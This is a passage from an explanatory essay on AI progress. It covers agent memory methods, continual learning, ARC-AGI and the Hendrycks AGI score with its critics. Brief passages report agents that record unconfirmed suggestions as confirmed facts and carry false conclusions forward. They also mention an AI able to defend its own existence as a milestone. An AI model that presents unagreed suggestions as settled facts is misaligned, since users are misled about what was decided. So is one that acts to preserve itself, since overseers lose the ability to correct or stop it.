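A long context keeps the exact wording of a session, but it gets expensive. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens at each step and the harness sends the whole record every time, the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens and all 100 requests contain about 5 million. Providers can store and reuse some of the computation for earlier text, which lowers the bill, but the model still has to use that text to compute every new token.

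A model may also fail to use a fact that is in its context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, describes tests in which models could use far less text than their advertised windows held and often missed information in the middle of the text. Even models with million-token windows did worse on very long histories.

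*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gives a simple example. Over several sessions, a user talks at length about a 20-gallon fish tank, describes a 5-gallon one, and mentions once that they look after a 1-gallon tank for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there are, the agent answers two instead of three, even though it has every session in its context and the question refers to the 1-gallon tank.

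### Retrieval from a store

A retrieval system saves text outside the model. It typically converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a question arrives, it finds the closest matching passages and adds them to the model's context. It can keep the original wording of far more text than fits in a context window. Ding and colleagues cite a comparison in which plain retrieval matched the best accuracy at less than an eighth of the cost of the most expensive memory product.

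However, similarity is a poor guide to which facts are still true. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of a store containing "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both sentences match a question about the cyclist's current team roughly equally well. Among real facts that had changed, retrieval returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

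A model that retrieves both the current and obsolete versions of a fact may still answer incorrectly. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four statements, including the current fact, and both answered every question correctly. When they replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The newer model, Qwen3-14B, did much better, and neither is a frontier model, so the best systems may make this mistake less often.

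This means an agent with a memory could do worse than one without. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a way to test this. A calendar in the prompt always gives the right room for a meeting, Room B, and only the stored memory varies. An agent without a memory can read the calendar, so if accuracy drops when the memory names another room, the memory caused the drop. A task such as "book my usual airline" can't reveal this harm, because an agent without a memory can only guess.

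Agents can also fail to use correct memories. In the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the system gave the agent the correct, latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. Models in the theory-of-mind tests had a similar problem when they identified what a character knew and then ignored it.

### Notes that a model writes for itself

Many products now rely on notes. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, the coding agent Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw keep lasting information in files. Notes are short, so they take little compute to read back, and they can contain a lesson without the full record of how the agent learned it. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that memory systems often did worse overall than plain retrieval of the original text, but helped in some cases, such as combining facts from different sessions or converting a phrase like "next Friday"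 into a date.

Notes tend to lose the qualifications that made a statement true. In a case from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to build an academy became a note that she was already building it. In the study, distorted notes raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with correct ones, depending on the model. Removing a needed note raised it by 92.8 to 99.5 points. A distorted note was almost as harmful as a missing one, and a missing note may at least prompt the agent to ask.

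Agents also record suggestions as facts when nobody has agreed to them. If an agent suggests holding a meeting in Lisbon and the user doesn't respond, the agent may record that the meeting is in Lisbon. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that two personal agents presented 86–100% of the unconfirmed suggestions in their memories as confirmed facts. One of the agents also kept outdated values in 27–47% of cases after the user had revised them.

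Rewriting notes makes an agent's memory worse, because each version builds on the errors in the last. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents that kept revising their lessons did worse than agents that kept the raw records. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had drawn its lessons from. Claude's vending business had collapsed in a similar way, as each false conclusion went into the record Claude used for its next decision.

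Memory probably doesn't cause every failure that occurs when an agent uses it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures by an agent with memory on tasks it had solved three times out of three without memory. An AI judge traced 52% of them to a memory that the agent had followed, most often because the memory was wrong. The judge found no link to memory in the other 48%, some of which were probably due to chance, since an agent that succeeds three times can still fail on the fourth.

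### Updates to the weights

Weights can store things that are hard to put into words, such as a writing style, without taking up space in the context. But training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ding and colleagues trace the finding to experiments from 1989.

Suppose a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, predicts a delivery price of *a* dollars for a standard parcel and *a* + *b* dollars for an express one. The correct prices are $2 and $10. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses only express parcels. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them together until both equal 5, which gives the correct express price of $10.

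Training then continues with only standard parcels. This lowers *a* from 5 to 2 and leaves *b* unchanged, because *b* doesn't affect the price of a standard parcel. The model now gets the standard price right, but its express price has fallen to $7.

The model could fit both prices, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8. Training finds these values if it alternates between the two kinds of parcel, because the error in the express price then halves every round, from $3 to $1.50 to 75 cents. A language model has billions of weights, but each one helps to produce many answers, so the same conflict arises. Mixing old examples with new ones reduces the damage, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

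Another approach freezes the main weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which limits the damage a bad update can do. Ding and colleagues describe research systems that learn this way while they work. However, nobody can delete a single fact from a set of weights as they could from a file, and a harmful update is hard to trace. A company with millions of users also has to choose between shared weights, which might reveal one customer's information to another, and a separate set for each customer, which costs more to run.

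These difficulties help explain why the products that AAIF describes store conversations and files instead of changing the model. Weight updates also have not clearly worked better in tests. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which external memory outperformed weight updates and forgetting grew worse as the interaction got longer. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that agents need both external memory and weight updates. Stored text would let agents learn quickly, and slower training would gradually turn selected experiences into lasting skills.

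### Patel's employee who improves over months

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the lack of continual learning is a huge obstacle to replacing human workers. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, with tasks such as tidying transcripts or choosing clips to post, and rated the models five out of ten. A model may start out better than a new employee, but it does not improve with experience. He still hired people because his editors noticed small things for themselves and worked out what his audience liked.

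Patel compares prompting to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from those alone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

The saxophone example overstates the problem for most office work, because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is unusually hard to describe. Patel accepts that programming suffers less, since so much of it is text. Even there, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the session summary omitted the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that mistake. His argument is strongest for lessons that nobody could have written down, such as what makes a clip appealing.

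When models write with Dwarkesh Patel, they learn something within a session. Their first few paragraphs are bad, but once he has rewritten one, their suggestions for the next improve. The models lose this progress when the session ends. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

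Companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. In the essay, which a forum reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he also argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a company can train a model once and give every user a copy that has the skill, which it can't do with a person, so the practice could be worth paying for even if each copy were able to learn Excel by itself.

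### Sutton and Javed's agents that learn from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the whole approach is wrong. They founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says there was once no need for the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. He thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

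Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it as its situation changes. More pretraining can't remove this need, and they regard training on artificial data as a "big mistake".

The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect that agents will always need new information, but it doesn't show that the information has to go into the weights, because an agent could also keep it in a file. The case for changing the weights also requires that a job involve more experience than an agent can store and search as text, or experience that text doesn't capture.

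Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm his group published in 2024 that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. The algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new, so his claim still needs to be demonstrated in a large language model. Oak Lab's goal is a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

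### Whether context and notes come close enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in 2025. He thought long contexts could supply much of what continual learning would add. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thought better learning could plausibly build on what models already do within a context. In a reply to Patel's essay, he argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning adjusts a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considered these differences of degree. He also thought that most useful tasks were beyond the AI of the time for other reasons.

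Later results partly support him. The time horizons METR measured grew from about an hour in February 2025 to about a working week in September 2026, although the models still did not learn from use. But models cannot always learn what they need from examples in their context. Fable 5.1, for instance, had examples and still made an overcrowded chart for Epoch.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents improve with experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that learns the database's quirks early can answer later questions with fewer queries, but a change halfway through makes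 some of its knowledge obsolete.

To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also had each system answer every question from a fresh start:

gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

A system that scores 40% from a fresh start and 55% with experience has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points. The table gives the average gain and cost of a run for systems based on two models.

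| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Growing playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for notes and the playbook, but retrieval did as well as full context with the same model at the same cost. The margins of error are also wide, at plus or minus nine percentage points for GPT-5.4 with full context.

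Agents learned most in sales forecasting and in mapping radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods. They learned almost nothing from a series of epidemiological studies, where misleading correlations seem to have confused them. They also often held on to early mistakes after being told their answers were wrong, which is close to Patel's complaint.

So context and notes produce some learning, but these systems achieved at most about a quarter of the possible improvement. It is hard to tell how a person would compare, because the study includes no human score and even an ideal learner would lose points while finding out how the database works. Experts did check that the tasks were realistic and learnable. The study also did not test weight updates, its tasks are much shorter than a job, and its models are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

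### Learning a new rule in the ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests measure learning over minutes. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so having read a lot helps little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by ARC Prize, puts the average human time at about 30 seconds.

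GPT-4 scored close to zero on the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In a 2020 competition, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had already solved about 20% of them. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The model learns by changing its weights, but catastrophic forgetting hardly matters because the program can discard the changed weights after each puzzle.

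OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. A reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another, all without changing its weights. The best models have since nearly solved ARC-AGI-1, and they score up to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each.

Training on similar puzzles may explain part of this improvement. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. Those are the standard codes for ARC-AGI colours, but the prompt had not mentioned the codes or named the test. ARC Prize suspects that some models have trained on so many similar puzzles, perhaps generated by other models, that they have less need to work out new rules on the spot.

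The games of ARC-AGI-3 make such practice less useful, because the private games used for scoring are deliberately different from the public ones. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human moves to AI moves. An AI that needs 20 moves where a person needs 10 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least about 4%. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, which means the model completed at most about an eighth of the levels, if later levels are given more weight.

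The table shows how scores changed after that, according to ARC Prize.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
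| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 had nearly solved the static puzzles but still did badly at the games, where the player has to gather its own evidence. Inferring a rule from prepared examples was therefore not enough. Two months later, GPT-6 played the games almost perfectly. Part of the improvement came from the harness, however, since GPT-6 Astra reached only 62.7% with just its own notes, a setup closer to the one used in March.

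ARC Prize tested Astra with the same weights in both harnesses. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with its own notes and 98.0% when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning. Preserving the reasoning also reduced the cost from about $38,000 to about $21,000, because Astra could reuse earlier work. This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules without changing its weights, and that written notes can lose much of what it has learned.

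Astra's result on these games is weaker evidence against Patel, whose editors improved over months. People finish most of the games within a few minutes, and the test doesn't require Astra to carry a lesson from one game to the next. Its learning is also expensive. The best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

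## A score for the distance to general intelligence

ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon each track one kind of ability, so neither measures how far a model is from matching people overall. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, combines many kinds of test into a single score, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

### Abilities taken from intelligence tests

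The researchers' standard is a well-educated adult, whose abilities they listed using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. This theory has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually also good at repeating lists of words, both tests probably depend on one underlying ability.

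*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest.

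### From test results to points

Each domain is worth 10 points, which the researchers divided among narrower abilities. They specified tasks rather than compiling a fixed dataset, so anyone can test a model by hand and make their own estimate of its score.

Some tasks have exact pass marks. The test for induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver uses the pattern in a grid of shapes to find the missing one. The model takes the test once in words and once in pictures. Each time, it gets 0 points for scoring below the human median, 1 point for scoring from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points for scoring higher. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points.

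Other marks leave room for judgment. A score above 95% on a set of grade-school word problems is enough for both arithmetic points but is not required. GPT-4 got both points even though OpenAI had reported a score of 92% on problems of this kind, so the researchers must have relied on other evidence as well.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
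| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

Reasoning and mathematics account for 13 of the 30 new points. Another 12, including the 2 for working memory, come from images and sound, because the version of GPT-4 that the researchers scored could process neither. The November 2023 essay had described this as one of the easier gaps to close. Most of the remaining points are for reading and writing, where GPT-4 had lost marks because its context window was short and because it received words as tokens rather than as individual letters.

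The total does not show how much a bigger pretraining run contributed. GPT-5 also had training in reasoning, new kinds of input and a longer context window, and the paper does not separate their effects.

Scores in three domains did not improve. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. In retrieval, they got 4 of the 6 points for fluency, which covers tasks such as listing many uses for a pencil, and none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. In speed, both got points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

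### Three points for theory of mind and planning

Within on-the-spot reasoning, theory of mind is worth 2 points and planning is worth 1. A model earns the theory-of-mind points by matching the human score on both ToMBench and FANToM, the test about who was present for which part of a conversation. It earns the planning point by solving at least 90% of the problems in Blocksworld and in Natural Plan, a set of scheduling puzzles.

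One sample puzzle is to plan a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London has to come in the middle. The stays add up to 16 days, but each of the two travel days counts for both cities. The solution is to spend days 1–7 in Reykjavik, 7–10 in London and 10–14 in Bucharest, in time for the meeting.

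GPT-4 got none of these 3 points and GPT-5 got all of them, so by this measure both gaps had closed by 2025. But GPT-5 did only slightly better than guessing on stories whose questions didn't mention what a character knew. The planning puzzles are also a limited test, because the model receives every constraint at the start and nothing goes wrong on the trip.

The score has no separate domain for long-term agency. It covers some abilities that agency requires, especially storing memories, but no task tests whether a model can pursue a goal for days and repair its own mistakes. Planning is worth as many points as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which the paper tests by asking the model to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. A model with no points for theory of mind, planning or adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback, worth 1 point) could still score 96%.

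The omission is partly deliberate, since the paper treats an AI that can operate indefinitely and defend its own existence as a separate milestone, which could come before or after AGI. But the omission means the score can miss a large part of recent progress. METR's time horizon rose from about two hours for GPT-5 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, and none of the score's domains would directly measure that change.

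A framework from Google DeepMind gives these abilities more prominence. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties, but two of them are social cognition and executive functions, which include planning and impulse control. They recommend also testing systems on complete real-world tasks, which tests of separate faculties cannot replace. They have not yet scored any real model, and they report large gaps in the available tests of social cognition and learning.

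### Khoja's estimate of what each missing part needs

GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI on this scale. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by Hendrycks's co-author Adam Khoja, discusses what it would take to close that gap. It distinguishes ordinary research and engineering from a "standard breakthrough", comparable to the first reasoning models, and from a "paradigm shift", comparable to pretrained transformers.

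| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacked | Evidence in October 2025 | What Khoja thought it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | No lasting learning after training | Standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | Fast with text, slow with images, sound and computer use | Ordinary engineering |
| Visual processing | 6 | 70.8% on a spatial reasoning test, against 88.9% for people | Ordinary engineering |
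| Working memory | 6 | 59.7% on a test of spatial memory, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Invented answers to over 30% of questions on one test; Claude models did so far less | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 4 | A startup's voice models beat those of the largest AI companies | Ordinary engineering |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Much better at the matrices in words than in pictures | Ordinary engineering |

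The last missing point is for general knowledge, which the analysis does not discuss. Khoja thought none of the gaps required a paradigm shift. He gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The argument is strongest where a test already showed rapid improvement, as in spatial memory, or where one company had done much better than another, as with hallucinations. It is weaker on intuitive physics, a part of visual processing. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to help but offered no trend to support this.

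Memory storage matters most to the forecast. The other nine domains add up to 90 points, so even a model with full marks in them would need at least 6 of the 10 storage points to pass 95%. Khoja and Hiscott argued that a breakthrough was within reach mainly by citing the attention companies were giving the problem, including an interview in which Amodei described possible methods. This attention is evidence of effort more than progress, and company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic.

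It is also unclear what would count as a solution. *A Definition of AGI* calls reliance on long contexts or outside databases a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness. But its sample tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. A 2026 agent could do both using saved notes. One grader might award the points, while another might refuse them because the model's weights had not changed. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, which favours awarding the points.

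### No published scores for the models of 2026

The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the published scores instead of testing a newer model. So there is no official score yet to check Khoja's forecast against.

A new score would have been useful in September, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced after the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It compares Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and notes that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities involved.

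Astra's known results would raise the score only slightly. It solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but this would add nothing because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics. Astra also played ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly. That benchmark is related to adaptation, which the paper measures with a card-sorting test, but even if Astra did as well on that test, it would gain only 1 point. The largest possible gains are in memory, vision, sound and speed, where Astra's results on mathematics and games are of little help.

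### How much a zero should count

Adding up domain scores lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. His alternative builds on the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, rather than the arithmetic mean.

| Scores in two domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
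|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is the same for all three systems. The geometric mean falls as the scores become less even, and a single score of zero makes it zero.

Both belong to a larger family of averages:

*Mₚ* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is a domain score, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and below 0 it penalises weak domains more heavily. Fourati averages *Mₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His GPT-5 calculation uses the 58% total from an earlier version of the paper.

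GPT-5 could hardly have scored much higher with a zero for memory storage. When *p* is below 0, a single zero brings the average close to zero, so that half of Fourati's range adds almost nothing to the score. A model with full marks in the other nine domains and a zero for storage would get about 38%, compared with 90% under the original method.

The formula is also undefined for a score of exactly zero when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score. This arbitrary number has a large effect on the geometric mean, which he gives as 16% for GPT-5. If the number were a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 8%. If GPT-5 had 3 of the 10 storage points instead of none, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

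Fourati argues that his stricter figures agree better with hard tests, since versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. The agreement may be a coincidence, because those puzzles do not test memory between sessions, vision or hearing, and GPT-6.2 has since nearly solved them. His figures also depend on how finely he divides the abilities. When he applied a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability fell from 70% to 19%, entirely because of its missing points for induction and adaptation.

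People with uneven abilities are a further problem for the method. A blind professor who scored zero for visual processing and full marks in the other nine domains could get at most about 38% on Fourati's measure. Hendrycks's team recognised the opposite danger, that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

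### Equal weights and tests designed for people

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that some weaknesses are more serious than others, which is a better reason to doubt the total. A system with 90% for speed and zero for memory storage gets 9 points from those two domains, and so does one with 90% for general knowledge and zero for speed. Reynolds argues that the first lacks something essential to general intelligence, whereas the second may only be slow. The geometric mean misses this difference because it treats every zero as equally damaging.

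Changing the weights would affect the total only moderately. If storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51%. Leaving out speed instead would raise the score from 57% to 60%. Burnell and colleagues do not include speed among their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

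Hendrycks's team chose equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other mental tasks, but this may not hold for AI. The same doubt applies to the domains, since psychologists derived them from patterns in human scores. If a person can plan a journey, that is evidence of many related abilities the test doesn't check, because people who have one usually have the others, but a language model may have learned to solve the planning task without them.

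A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Repeating a list of nonsense words is hard for people because they have to hold it in mind, but a language model has the list in its context window. GPT-4's full marks for working memory with text are therefore weak evidence of how well it would keep track of a long project. Conversely, it lost the point for working with letters partly because it receives text as tokens instead of individual letters, much as poor eyesight might lower someone's reading score.

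Another way of summarising models' abilities gives GPT-4 a far higher score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their results, so the models' abilities in these subjects did rise and fall together. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 58, and 100 is the score of the best model in the sample, o1-preview. The tests involve no vision, hearing or memory between sessions. Only Hendrycks's figure is meant to show GPT-4's distance from a human standard, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

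The human standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. To get full marks, a person would need multivariable calculus, competition-level algebra and a score in the top tenth on the matrices. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything it tests, and that a college degree alone would not be enough. Many people with general intelligence would therefore score below 100%. Burnell and colleagues would avoid this problem by giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of them a model beats in each faculty.

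### Why 57% is not a measure of work or time

The points do not represent equal amounts of ability. A model that solves 89% of Blocksworld problems gets the same zero for planning as one that solves none. GPT-4 got zero for on-the-spot reasoning because it missed the pass marks, even though it solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems and three-quarters of Kosinski's theory-of-mind tasks.

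The score leaves out specialised professional skills, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of people's work. In the month Hendrycks's team published the score, the best agent in the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd cites the 57% alongside abilities in which models were still weaker than human experts, such as leading a company, which the score does not measure.

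The percentage is just as poor a guide to the remaining time. The score rose by about one point a month in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate it would pass 95% in the second half of 2028, close to the middle of Khoja's forecast. But this projection assumes that the remaining points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones, many of which came from adding images and sound to a model that had neither. The score for memory storage did not rise at all between the two models, so the same method applied to that domain alone would predict no future progress.

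## The 2024 forecast that scaling would turn GPT-4 into general intelligence by 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast on what companies put into their models rather than on the models' scores. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he found it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. That is what he means by AGI, though he allows that robotics might take longer.

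### Ten times more effective compute every year

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, mostly because companies spent more. Better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Combined, the two increase "effective compute", the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result, about tenfold a year.

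| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6 (best guess 5) |

The best guess of five orders of magnitude means a 100,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner describes this as four years of growth, but four years at his rates gives only a factor of 10,000. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 gives 4.8 years and a factor of about 63,000. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, and counting from then is enough to reach 100,000.

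The estimate for algorithms is the less certain of the two. The best data came from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, but with wider margins of error. The leading companies had also stopped publishing their algorithmic improvements.

His third source of progress, "unhobbling", is not part of this sum. It means removing obvious obstacles that keep a model from using what it has learned. For example, people rated a small model trained with human feedback as highly as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. On a set of METR's agent tasks, the same pretrained GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time on its own, 20% in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40% later, with better fine-tuning, tools and a better harness.

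Aschenbrenner thought that three more changes would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. The model would need to learn about its employer as a new recruit does, use a computer as people do, and think for much longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months.

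He roughly estimated the benefit of longer thinking from experiments with the board game Hex, in which 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing power during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models worked the same way, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be equivalent to about three more of pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But a game of Hex always ends with a clear winner, while a model working on a research project often has no such signal of success.

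### From exam results to a researcher's job

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow about as much from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He therefore expected an equally large jump in ability, to models that could outperform people with PhDs.

The argument depends most on this step, which has the least support. GPT-4 did far better on exams than in programming contests, so its abilities didn't match any single school age. Even if they had, the next 100,000-fold increase might not add as many years of schooling as the last one.

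Aschenbrenner answered that GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence, and that its remaining weaknesses were mostly due to hobbling. He also pointed to the record of people who had bet against the technology. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, but GPT-4 did so two months later.

His other main example is MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The best models solved about 5% of them in 2021, when "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced the test and predicted that scaling alone would be an impractical way to solve the rest. Models reached 50% within a year and more than 90% by 2024. According to a footnote in the essay, Minerva, the model that reached 50%, made 64 attempts at each problem and used the most common answer. The prediction was therefore wrong about how long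 progress would take, but partly right that it would need more than larger models.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

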